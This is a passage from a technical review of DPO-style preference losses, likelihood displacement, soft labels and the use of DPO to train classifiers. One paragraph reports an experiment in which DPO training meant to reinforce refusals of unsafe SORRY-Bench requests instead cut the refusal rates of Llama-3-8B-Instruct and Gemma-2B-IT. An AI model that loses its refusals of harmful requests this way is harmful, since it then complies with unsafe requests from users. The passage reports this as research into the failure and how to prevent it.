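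Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe these losses in *C-3DPO* as classification, where the class is which of the two outputs won. DPO uses a hard label of 1 for the winner. IPO in effect uses a soft label of sigmoid(1/2), or about 0.62, as if 62% of annotators had preferred the winner in every pair. The soft label makes the target margin finite, and an ordinary logistic loss with the same label would have the same best margin.

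A fixed target can leave the policy favouring the wrong output when the reference model strongly favours it. Suppose the reference gives the rejected output about 3,000 times the probability of the chosen one, a difference of 8 in log-probability. At β = 0.1, IPO's loss is zero once training has narrowed that difference by 5, when the policy is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected output. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states that, for the policy to rank every pair correctly, the target must be large enough to overcome the reference's bias on each one.

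Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss and assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε) × log sigmoid(m) − ε × log sigmoid(−m).

The weight is 1 − ε − sigmoid(m), which reaches zero at m = ln((1 − ε) / ε). With an error rate ε of 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. This loss is usually called conservative DPO (cDPO), though Sun and colleagues call it rDPO.

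For pairs with a true preference of 0.7, the right setting is ε = 0.3, which again gives 0.85. We can't estimate ε from one label per pair, but a second label on a few hundred pairs gives a usable estimate if annotators err independently. Two annotators would then agree on 82% of pairs when ε is 0.1 and on 58% when it is 0.3. Even a good estimate is an average, so it makes the model too unsure about pairs on which everybody would agree and too sure about evenly divided ones.

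Early stopping ends training while the margins are still moderate, without changing the loss. This works because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. If m were the only parameter, moving it from 0 to 4.6 would take about ten times as long as moving it from 0 to 2.2. But training stops for all pairs at once, and their margins grow at different speeds. Fisch and colleagues show in a simplified model that the chosen output loses probability faster when it resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough for those pairs leaves the more distinct pairs underfitted. Choosing when to stop also requires held-out pairs, and a team with 3,000 labels can spare only a few hundred, too few to detect small changes in accuracy.

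Bounding the margin helps less reliably than the theory suggests. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3-8B had an unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 42.7% with DPO, 43.7% with label smoothing and 35.9% with IPO, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With Mistral-7B the figures were 20.2%, 20.9% and 19.3%, which are too close to separate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) measured win rates against answers from PaLM 2-L, a Google model. IPO scored 91.1% and DPO 86.2% on a dataset about helpfulness, but on a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, IPO scored 56.2% and DPO 83.2%. So IPO's finite target can also stop training too soon, presumably where the policy needs to move further from the reference.

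### A wider margin with a less probable chosen output

Every loss so far depends on a difference between the chosen and rejected outputs, so the loss can fall while both outputs become less likely. If the chosen output's log-probability drops from −40 to −45 and the rejected one's from −50 to −70, the gap grows from 10 to 25, but the chosen output becomes about 148 times less likely.

Asadi and colleagues describe this as one equation with two unknowns. Take β = 1, a smoothing rate of 1/11, and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen output and 0.01 for the rejected one. The smoothed loss is lowest whenever the chosen output is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.002 and 0.0001. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes the same gap in IPO, which keeps the ratio of the two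 probabilities near the reference's ratio but doesn't keep either probability near its own reference value.

A small example shows where the missing probability goes. Suppose a model writes two-word outputs from the vocabulary "very", "clear" and "vague", choosing each word independently, with all three equally likely at first. The chosen output is "very clear" and the rejected one is "very vague". Both contain "very", so the model can widen the margin only by favouring "clear" over "vague". Early in training, the probability of "very clear" rises from 0.11 to 0.16. It then falls to 0.05, while "clear clear", which no annotator saw, reaches 0.90. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that, in models that ignore word order, probability moves towards outputs that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen output from the rejected one.

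In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen output's probability, which they measured in real models. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement and allowed a one-token answer. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. In every setting, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at the worst point of training.

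The drop in the preferred answer's probability was sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

This happens because a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the network's internal vector for the text so far. DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen token "No" is (2, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), where the first coordinate stands for negation. The push is then in the direction (−1, 1), which changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes"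 by +3. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the negation they share has mostly cancelled out of the difference, and the score of "Yes" rises most.

This affects how the model scores responses as well as how it writes them. In the example, the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No" is higher than under the reference model, so the implicit reward ranks "Yes" above "No" even though it ranks the training pair correctly. A test on pairs like those in training might never reveal the error.

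Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long outputs, many competing pairs or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues found it without those conditions, and with IPO too. They found that displacement depends on how similarly the model represents the two outputs. To calculate their measure of similarity, the CHES score, they sum the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each output, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen output's sum. They took five groups of 512 pairs from each of two preference datasets, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the chosen outputs' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest group. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other was not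 a useful predictor of these changes.

A safety experiment shows how much damage pairs of similar answers can do. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two answers to each from the model to be trained, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose the better one. Although DPO training aimed only at refusal, it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

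Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Results were similar when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen answers also prevented the fall, but with a smaller gain. This is a problem for a team with few labels, because the standard way to make pairs is to sample two answers from the same model, which can produce many harmful pairs. But computing CHES takes only one pass of the model over the two outputs, so the team could check the score under both possible labels before paying an annotator.

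Asadi and colleagues address the problem with C-3DPO, which adds a penalty to the loss that discourages the two probabilities from moving in the same direction. One version penalizes moving the sum of the two log-probabilities away from its reference value. In their example with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, keeping the sum at that value leaves only one solution, about 0.063 and 0.003. They prove that the chosen output must gain probability if the constraint holds exactly and the loss is at its minimum. They also report better chat-benchmark scores than DPO on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

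Some decline in probability is normal, however, when the reference model has already learned to imitate the chosen outputs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that in open-ended writing the policy may have to move away from both outputs to find something better, whereas in mathematics and programming moving away from a correct answer is usually harmful.

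### Matching the margins of an explicit reward model

The remedy proposed by Fisch and colleagues is to replace the annotator's single bit with a number. They train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs, compute the difference between its scores for two outputs, and train the policy to make its own margin equal that difference:

(explicit score difference − m)².

If the reward model scores the two outputs 0.85 apart, the best margin is 0.85. The order of the outputs no longer matters, and the pair doesn't need a label. A team with 3,000 labels could train the reward model on those and then match margins on any number of unlabelled pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that if such pairs cover every possible output, the resulting policy is the one RLHF would find for the same reward.

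The reward model's scores must be sensible as well as finite. It trains on the same single label per pair with the same logistic loss, so its margins would also grow without limit if training never stopped. It therefore helps only if it is easier to regularise than the policy or generalises better from the same pairs.

To test the method, Fisch and colleagues deliberately biased the training data by summary length. They trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used it to relabel all the pairs. From these they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full data. They scored the trained policies' summaries with the oracle. When the longer summary won half the time or less in the training set, every method that matched explicit margins beat DPO and IPO. The best method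 usually used an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases, and trained the policy to match whichever model it already fit most closely.

Without an artificial bias, the advantage nearly disappeared. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, with an AI judge, the ensemble version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons and DPO did so in 64.2%. Against DPO, the ensemble version won 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%, while the version with one reward model won and lost 48.2% each.

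A finite best margin also wasn't enough to explain the gains. Fisch and colleagues tested a DPO variant with an added KL term, which bounds the margin in their analysis, but it didn't match the distillation methods. The explicit scores themselves seem to carry useful information. It is unclear how much they would help with 3,000 pairs, because every training set had 30,000 and a reward model fitted to fewer pairs would be a worse teacher. The ensemble also requires knowing the misleading feature in advance. Its designers knew it was length and built the five subsets around it.

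### Soft labels, and good classifiers that write worse text

A soft label records the estimated share of people who prefer an output, such as 0.7, instead of just the winner. The obvious way to use it is to replace 1 − ε in the label-smoothing loss with each pair's soft label. For a soft label of 0.7, the loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.85, the same as if ten annotators had split seven to three.

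*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes a different loss, GDPO, which multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label:

−log sigmoid((2p − 1) × m).

The factor is 0 at p = 0.5, so the pair has no effect. It rises to 0.1 at p = 0.55 and 0.9 at p = 0.95. For any p above 0.5, still no finite margin minimizes the loss. When a pair with p = 0.7 has reached a margin of 4, the smoothed loss has a weight of −0.28 and reduces the margin, while GDPO has a weight of 0.07 and continues to widen it slowly. GDPO thus reduces the influence of doubtful pairs without fitting their probabilities.

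The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and four datasets of about 42,000 to 93,000 pairs. The soft labels were the probabilities that the larger PaLM 2-L assigned to each output being better, averaged over the two orders of presentation. The researchers also built many pairs with intermediate labels, because in the usual datasets PaLM 2-L almost always gave one output a probability above 95%.

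On the everyday plans, GDPO won 72.4% of comparisons against GPT-4, DPO won 66.2%, and cDPO, the smoothed loss with soft labels, won only 35.7%. The differences were smaller on the helpfulness dataset, where GDPO won 88.9% of comparisons against PaLM 2-L, DPO won 86.2% and cDPO won 83.3%.

Yet cDPO had the highest average accuracy of the three at classification, in which the researchers used each trained policy's implicit rewards to predict which of two plans the AI judge would prefer. All three did well on pairs like those in training, where DPO reached 94.0%. On pairs that matched a plan from PaLM 2-L with one from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy fell to 61.6% and 66.3% respectively, and GDPO's fell less.

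A policy can predict preferences accurately and still write poor text. Suppose the reference model writes a mediocre answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, 70% of annotators prefer the good one, and β = 1. The correct margin of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the good answer by 7/3, which raises its probability to 0.21. The policies in these experiments always wrote their most probable next token, so a policy with this margin would give the mediocre answer every time, even though its implicit reward predicts the 70% preference rate exactly. An exaggerated margin of 3 raises the good answer's probability to 0.69, and the policy would then write that answer. DPO's overconfidence can therefore improve the text it produces, even though it makes DPO a poor estimate of human agreement.

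These results fit the mathematics experiments by Yuan and colleagues, in which the best scorer was a weak solver. A developer who wants to use the implicit reward as a judge may do better with smoothed or soft labels. In the soft-label experiments, PaLM 2-L both produced the labels and judged the outputs, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. The researchers leave labels from human votes to future work. Such labels would require several judgements per pair, and three votes can yield only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), of which 0 and 1 are hard labels.

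## Using preference margins to train classifiers

A preference pair can also come from an ordinary labelled example. Suppose a team wants to detect threats and has 3,000 messages, each marked "yes" or "no". If the correct label becomes the chosen output and the wrong label the rejected one, the team gets 3,000 preference pairs without further annotation. It could train on these pairs with DPO, but it could also train a standard classifier on the original labels, so the preference loss is worth using only if it does something better than standard training.

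Class labels are an easy case for the implicit reward in one respect. The same few label tokens appear in every pair, so the scorer only has to generalise to new inputs, not to unseen output tokens.

### The DPO loss for two labels

Let "yes" and "no" be single tokens, and write z for the policy's log-odds between them:

z = log π(yes | input) − log π(no | input).

Write z₀ for the same quantity under the reference model. If the correct label is "yes", the margin is

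β [log π(yes) − log π_ref(yes)] − β [log π(no) − log π_ref(no)] = β(z − z₀).

If the correct label is "no", the sign flips. With y = 1 for "yes" and y = −1 for "no", the DPO loss is therefore

−log sigmoid(y × β(z − z₀)).

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label. When the model chooses only between these two labels, its probability for "yes" is sigmoid(z), and cross-entropy is

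−log sigmoid(y × z).

Both losses are logistic regression. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-odds from those of the model being trained and multiplies the difference by β. If β is 1 and the reference model gives both labels equal probability, the two losses are identical. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), a paper on image generators, also describes DPO as logistic regression on relative log-odds. The classification view of Asadi and colleagues applies literally to class labels, because the preferred output is the label the developer wants to predict.

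The reference term changes how much each example affects training early on. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to z has magnitude 1 − sigmoid(y × z), the probability the model gives the wrong label. Under DPO, the magnitude is β × [1 − sigmoid(y × β(z − z₀))]. At the start of training z equals z₀, so the magnitude is β/2 for every example, including those the model already classifies correctly.

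Suppose the model starts with 100 labelled messages. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 90 of them and 0.2 on the other 10. The 10 mistakes supply 64% of the total weight under cross-entropy but 10% under DPO. DPO also keeps training on easy messages for much longer, because at β = 0.1 the log-odds must move by 22 before an example's weight falls to a fifth of its starting value.

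### Probability that leaves the labels

A language model can write any token, so "yes" and "no" share their probability with the rest of the vocabulary. Cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary equals the two-label version plus a penalty:

−log π(correct label) = −log sigmoid(y × z) − log [π(yes) + π(no)].

DPO has no counterpart to the last term. In the simplest form of likelihood displacement, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" might fall from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.006 and 0.003. This leaves z at 0.69 and the DPO loss unchanged, but cross-entropy rises by 4.6. The classifier still ranks the labels correctly, but when it generates text freely, it will usually produce something other than "yes" or "no".

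The developer can avoid the problem by comparing only the label probabilities and ignoring other tokens, or by adding a cross-entropy term to the loss. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trains a model to judge answers, using correct judgements as chosen outputs and incorrect ones as rejected. It adds a small cross-entropy term on the correct judgement to prevent over-optimisation. A network with a separate classification layer doesn't have the problem, because that layer outputs only class probabilities.

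### What the margin learns when the representation is fixed

Each token's score is the dot product of its vector and h(x), the network's internal representation of the input x, so z equals w · h(x), where w is the vector for "yes" minus the vector for "no". If training changes only these vectors, the margin in favour of "yes" is

β w · h(x) − β z₀(x),

a linear classifier on the input's representation plus an offset that the reference model fixes for each input. Usually the reference is a copy of the starting policy. Then z₀(x) is w₀ · h(x), where w₀ is the starting value of w, and the margin simplifies to β(w − w₀) · h(x).

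This margin is zero for every input when training begins. DPO therefore fits a linear classifier from scratch, because the contribution of the old label vectors cancels out. Cross-entropy instead starts from w₀ and corrects it. In practice, training usually changes h(x) too, so this linear description is an approximation that is most accurate when training changes the network only slightly.

### Two decision rules

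A model trained with DPO can predict a label in two ways. The policy predicts "yes" if z, its log-odds of "yes", is above 0, while the implicit reward ranks "yes" first if z is above the reference's log-odds, z₀. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 under the reference to 0.8 under the policy, the policy still predicts "yes". But the implicit reward ranks "no" first because "yes" has lost probability, and the margin is −0.08 at β = 0.1.

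With unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, the implicit reward is right. If a share p of annotators would label such a message "yes", the DPO loss is lowest where

β(z − z₀) = log [p / (1 − p)].

The policy's log-odds are then z₀ + log [p / (1 − p)] / β, so they still depend on the reference model's log-odds, z₀. A small β makes z₀ nearly irrelevant. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the second term is 4.05, so the policy wrongly predicts "no" only if the reference model gave "no" a probability above 0.98. At β = 1, a probability above 0.6 is enough.

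With few labels, the policy's prediction may well be more accurate than the implicit reward's. Before training, the implicit reward gives every possible label the same score, while the policy is as accurate as the reference model, perhaps 85%. After a few steps on 20 messages, most of the policy's predictions still depend on the reference model's knowledge, whereas the implicit reward depends only on what those messages changed. A team can compute both predictions from the same log-probabilities, so comparing them on held-out messages takes almost no work beyond labeling those messages.

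### Confidence

The two readings also give different levels of confidence. Suppose the reference is neutral, so that z₀ = 0, and 60% of annotators would label a message "yes". Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. DPO loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when 0.1 × z = 0.405, so z is 4.05 and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.98. The sigmoid of the margin, 0.1 × z, still gives the correct 0.6. A developer who takes the policy's probability at face value would treat "yes" as nearly certain when annotators are split 60 to 40.

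Setting β to 1 removes the problem only if the reference is neutral. If the reference already gives "yes" its correct probability of 0.6, DPO adds the log-odds of the labels to the same log-odds from the reference. This counts the evidence twice, and the policy ends at 0.69. Smoothing the labels doesn't calibrate the policy either. A smoothing rate of 0.1 stops the margin at 2.2, but at β = 0.1 the policy's log-odds still move by 22.

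In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested how these objectives affect confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, on seven question-answering and classification tasks. They used the same training data for cross-entropy and DPO. For DPO, the rejected output was a randomly drawn wrong label and β was 0.05. To measure calibration error, they sorted test examples into ten equal groups by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table shows the four tasks whose outputs were class labels or answer options.

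| Task | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, DPO | Calibration error before training | Calibration error, cross-entropy | Calibration error, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.105 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 90.4% | 89.5% | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.101 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 83.5% | 81.8% | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.172 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 91.3% | 89.4% | 0.182 | 0.040 | 0.100 |

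DPO was nearly as accurate as cross-entropy but had far worse calibration. A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its error rate. On BoolQ, the DPO model was wrong 10.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.105, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on almost every example. The other three tasks show the same pattern.

The starting model, however, was already overconfident, with an error rate of 15.6% and a calibration error of 0.149 on BoolQ. Xie and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the reinforcement learning at the end of Qwen3's original training, and the lower calibration error after DPO to better accuracy. The experiment therefore shows only that DPO failed to fix overconfidence, not that DPO caused it. AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, gives better evidence of harm. Averaged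 over all seven tasks, it rose from 0.806 to 0.879 with cross-entropy and fell to 0.785 with DPO.

The explanation Xie and colleagues give for the result largely matches the derivation. DPO fits the probability that one output beats another, but its loss does not make the policy's own probabilities match how often the policy is right. Xie and colleagues took confidence from those probabilities, so it remains untested whether sigmoid(margin) would have been well calibrated. With few labels it probably wouldn't be, because when each example has only one label, training keeps increasing the margin and pushes sigmoid(margin) towards 0 or 1 too. Cross-entropy has the same weakness, but its log-odds need to grow only a tenth as far as DPO's at β = 0.1 to reach the same loss.

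### Several classes

With more than two classes, the developer has to choose which wrong label to pair with the correct one as the rejected option. If the topics are sport, business, politics and science, a news article about sport gives three possible pairs. Training on only one pair does not directly lower the scores of the other two wrong labels, whereas cross-entropy lowers the score of every wrong label in proportion to its current probability.

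Drawing the rejected label at random works well on average. If articles of a certain kind belong to class A with probability p_A and to class B with probability p_B, then A is the preferred label in a fraction p_A / (p_A + p_B) of the pairs that contain both. The loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards differ by log(p_A / p_B). This holds for every pair of classes at once, so the rewards recover all the class probabilities, given enough examples.

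Choosing the most probable wrong label as the rejected output can distort the scores, although it seems more efficient because it concentrates training on likely mistakes. Suppose the reference model ranks business first, politics second and sport third for a group of similar articles, and their true labels are 50% business, 30% politics and 20% sport. The rejected output is politics when the label is business, and business when the label is politics or sport. Sport is sometimes chosen and never rejected, so the loss keeps falling as the score for sport rises. With enough training, the implicit reward would rank sport first, even though it is the least likely class.

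Asadi and colleagues avoid the choice by extending their classification view from pairs to lists. They use a softmax to turn the implicit rewards of all the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If the list contains every class label, the loss becomes ordinary multiclass logistic regression, with scores again measured relative to the reference model. Each example then raises the correct label's implicit reward relative to those of all the other labels. If the labels are single tokens, this takes no extra passes through the network, because the model computes all their probabilities together.

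### Rare classes

In the earlier case where only 30 of the 3,000 messages are threats, the pairs favour "no" by 99 to 1. If the model can't yet tell the messages apart, the best single margin for all of them is log(30 / 2,970), or about −4.6. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference, the policy's log-odds fall to −46. This gives "yes" a probability of about 10^−20, whereas training with cross-entropy would settle at a probability of 0.01.

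This matters because detectors of rare events rarely use a threshold of 0.5. A message with a margin of −2 has a 12% chance of being a threat, twelve times the average, and may well deserve a human check. Its policy probability is about 2 in a billion. A 5% threshold on sigmoid(margin) would catch the message, but the same threshold on the policy's probability would miss it.

Repeating each threat pair 99 times balances the two classes and brings the common margin back to 0. The team can subtract 4.6 from each margin afterwards to restore the original rates. But the scorer still has only 30 distinct threats to learn from, and repeating them makes it easier for the scorer to memorise their wording.

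### DPO against cross-entropy in experiments

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, made perhaps the most direct comparison of cross-entropy and DPO. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. A separate layer produced the two class scores, and each DPO pair contrasted the correct label with the wrong one. Accuracy on development data was 89.87% with cross-entropy alone, 89.46% with DPO alone, and 90.05% with cross-entropy followed by DPO.

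These differences are too small to favour either loss. Feng and Yang ran each setting once, chose the best checkpoint on the same development data and call their results descriptive. The results are also close partly because the DPO loss they give has no reference model. Without z₀, DPO for two labels is cross-entropy with the log-odds multiplied by β, which they set to 0.2. The main remaining difference is that their DPO loss weights examples more evenly. An example whose correct label has a probability of 0.01 gets 99 times the weight of one whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 under cross-entropy, and 2.5 times under their DPO loss.

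Their comparison used 283,000 labelled pairs of questions, so it can't show how DPO behaves when labels are few. They varied the amount of data only for cross-entropy, where accuracy was 78.7% with 2,830 examples, 83.9% with 28,300 and 88.7% with 283,000. Each tenfold increase in labels added about five points, while the choice of loss changed accuracy by less than 0.6 points.

Two studies with far fewer labels used DPO as a second stage after cross-entropy. Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, classified Indian social-media posts as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous speech. They coded the classes as the single tokens 0, 1 and 2 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,156 posts. They then applied DPO to another 790 posts, using the most probable wrong class as the rejected output.

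The usual measure for such tasks is F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct (precision) with the share of true cases found (recall). Macro-F1 averages it over the classes. In this study macro-F1 fell from 69.5 to 68.4 after DPO, with most of the loss in exclusionary speech, already the hardest class, where F1 fell from 52.4 to 50.2. A one-point change on 987 test posts could easily be due to chance, but the DPO model did no better despite having seen 25% more labelled posts. Mahajan and Rangaswamy conclude that DPO doesn't suit classification, but one run with one way of choosing rejected labels is weak evidence for such a general claim. Their rule for choosing the rejected class can distort scores when labels are uncertain, and they note that human annotators often disagree about this kind of content.

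*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Gupta, Kumar and Sinha, 2026) reports a small gain from DPO. Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect polarising posts, using 3,222 labelled examples in English. The model wrote a structured rationale before its label. To build the DPO pairs, they sampled several outputs per post and paired those with the correct label against those with the wrong one. The first row below gives the results of their cross-entropy model on 1,452 test posts.

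| Training | Macro-F1 | Missed polarising posts | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.780 | 158 | 137 | 295 |
| Then DPO on 330 pairs | 0.789 | 132 | 155 | 287 |
| Then DPO on 721 pairs | 0.764 | 64 | 274 | 338 |

DPO mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Lowering the cross-entropy classifier's threshold would make a similar trade without any preference pairs. The 330 pairs were what remained of the 721 after duplicates and pairs with mismatched lengths were removed, so quality and quantity changed together, and the table does not show that fewer pairs are better.

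Gupta and colleagues wanted fewer missed posts, so they ranked correct outputs first, false alarms second and misses last. That ranking can't have caused the shift in the classifier's threshold. The only possible error on a polarising post is a miss, and the only possible error on a harmless post is a false alarm. No pair therefore compares the two errors, and the ranking only favours correct outputs over incorrect ones. A likelier cause is the mix of posts used to build the pairs, which moves a classifier's threshold in the same way as repeating examples of a rare class.

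Gupta and colleagues also applied DPO to a model trained to write only the label, and its macro-F1 dropped from 0.781 to 0.699. The preference pairs still contained rationales, which this model had not been trained to produce, so the drop probably reflects the mismatch in format. Rationales also complicate the loss, because the implicit reward is a sum over all tokens. When the label is one token among dozens, the margin can widen through changes in wording unrelated to the class.

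DPO on class labels can teach a model a new judgement task. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, has three labels: version A is better, version B is better, or a tie. It splits the data by question before building pairs, so that no test question appears in training. In the condition where the advertising was labelled as such, DPO on 23,530 rows raised accuracy on held-out questions from 40.3% to 47.9%, and the trained model beat eight frontier models used as judges without further training. Training with cross-entropy on the same labels might have done as well.

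None of these studies varies the number of labels for both losses, the comparison that would be most useful to a team with 3,000 labels. Xie, Feng, Gupta and their colleagues also take the predicted label from the policy, so using the implicit reward to choose a class label remains largely untested. Until someone runs those tests, cross-entropy is the safer default for plain classification. It roughly matched or exceeded DPO's accuracy in each direct comparison, gave much better confidence estimates, and needs neither a reference model nor a value for β.

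### Comparing two inputs under one label

Comparisons can give a classifier information that ordinary labels can't. Two reviews may both be labeled "positive" although one is ecstatic and the other lukewarm. A DPO pair contrasts two labels for one review, so it doesn't show which review is the clearer case. Kim, Shin and Kang (2023) collected this information in *Prefer to Classify*. Their method, P2C, uses judgments of which of two texts fits a given label better.

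P2C trains RoBERTa, a text-classification network, on class labels and comparisons together. Next to the classification layer it adds three preference heads, small networks that take a text's representation and its label and output a score. The heads learn from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, with the two texts in place of two outputs. When the classifier gives the less fitting text a higher probability for the label, another loss term pushes the two probabilities towards the right order. On the sentiment dataset DynaSent-R2, adding the three heads raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.1%, adding the ordering term raised it to 72.7%, and picking informative pairs raised it to 73.1%.

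Kim and colleagues also asked how best to spend an annotation budget. They started with 7,500 labelled sentences from DynaSent-R2 and added either 5,000 more labelled sentences or 5,000 comparisons between sentences they already had.

| Added data | Accuracy | Accuracy on disputed sentences | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 59.3% | 9.3% |
| 5,000 class labels | 71.2% | 57.9% | 9.2% |
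| 5,000 comparisons by GPT-3 | 71.5% | 61.8% | 6.6% |
| 5,000 comparisons from vote counts | 71.4% | 61.2% | 6.8% |
| 5,000 comparisons by crowd workers | 71.7% | 62.1% | 6.1% |

The accuracies vary by more than a point between random seeds, so the overall gain from comparisons is indistinguishable from the gain from labels. Comparisons help with calibration and with the sentences on which annotators disagreed. This makes sense, because a comparison trains the classifier to be less sure of the lukewarm review, while another "positive" label does not. The crowd workers' comparisons also had an advantage in selection, because after a random first batch of 1,000, Kim and colleagues chose the remaining 4,000 pairs for the differences between the preference heads' predictions.

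P2C's advantage was larger when labels were few. On DynaSent-R2, it scored 58.9% against 54.9% for ordinary training with 250 examples, and 69.8% against 68.7% with 4,000. But P2C had preference information that the ordinary classifier lacked, so the gains reflect the extra data as much as the method. Kim and colleagues report that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $800 and the same number from GPT-3 cost $8. Comparisons from vote counts were free because the dataset already recorded five annotators' votes on each sentence. A team can use vote counts this way only if it collected several votes per example and kept the individual votes.

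### A separate head for the score

In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) kept the usual comparison of two outputs but scored them with a Direct Preference Head instead of token probabilities. The head maps the network's representation at the end of an answer to one number, like an explicit reward model that shares its network with the policy. They made most of the training pairs from labelled datasets, with the correct answer as the chosen output and a random wrong answer as the rejected one.

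The experiments used two losses for the head. The contrastive loss is the smoothed logistic loss on the margin. The separable loss treats each answer as its own example and is in effect cross-entropy with "correct" and "incorrect" as the classes. With the smoothing rate of 0.1 used in the experiments, it pushes the scores of correct answers towards 2.2 and those of wrong answers towards −2.2. A separable score has a meaningful zero, so a developer can apply one threshold to every question, which the implicit reward doesn't allow.

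Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović found that, with their largest head, the separable loss did better than the contrastive loss on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (75.2 against 74.0), and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test (57.6 against 56.0). The contrastive loss did better on commonsense questions (58.3 against 57.1). They suggest that several answers to such questions are plausible but only one counts as correct, so asking which of two answers is better is fairer than calling one wrong.

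The main experiment fine-tuned a 551-million-parameter model with cross-entropy, then trained it further on the head's loss and a smoothed DPO loss together. The table compares the fine-tuned model with two ways of choosing answers from the final model.

| Test | Fine-tuned model, token probabilities | Final model, token probabilities | Final model, preference head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (without one small task) | 72.0 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
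| Commonsense questions | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| RACE | 53.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

The difference between the first and second columns is weak evidence about DPO, because the final model trained for 23,040 more steps, and using cross-entropy for those steps might have worked equally well. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, since both scores come from the same trained network. The head was better on average, but it added 19 million parameters and its results varied by task. On HellaSwag, the head scored 59.4% and the other method 44.8%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the head scored 68.8% and the other method 72.4%.

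The head depended on training the rest of the network along with it. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also trained heads on frozen Qwen1.5 models, which kept the representation of each answer fixed. On the 1.8-billion-parameter base model, the head raised the GLUE score from 47.0 to 59.2 but scored only 46.6 on RACE, where the model's own token probabilities reached 68.1. Freezing the network is attractive when labels are few because it leaves far fewer parameters to fit, but here it lost much of the model's existing ability on RACE.

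## Mathematical results on learning from a limited number of pairs

Some theorists studying scarce preference data bound the error that remains after training on n pairs. Others calculate how a single training step changes the score of an output that no annotator has seen.

### Error bounds for linear rewards

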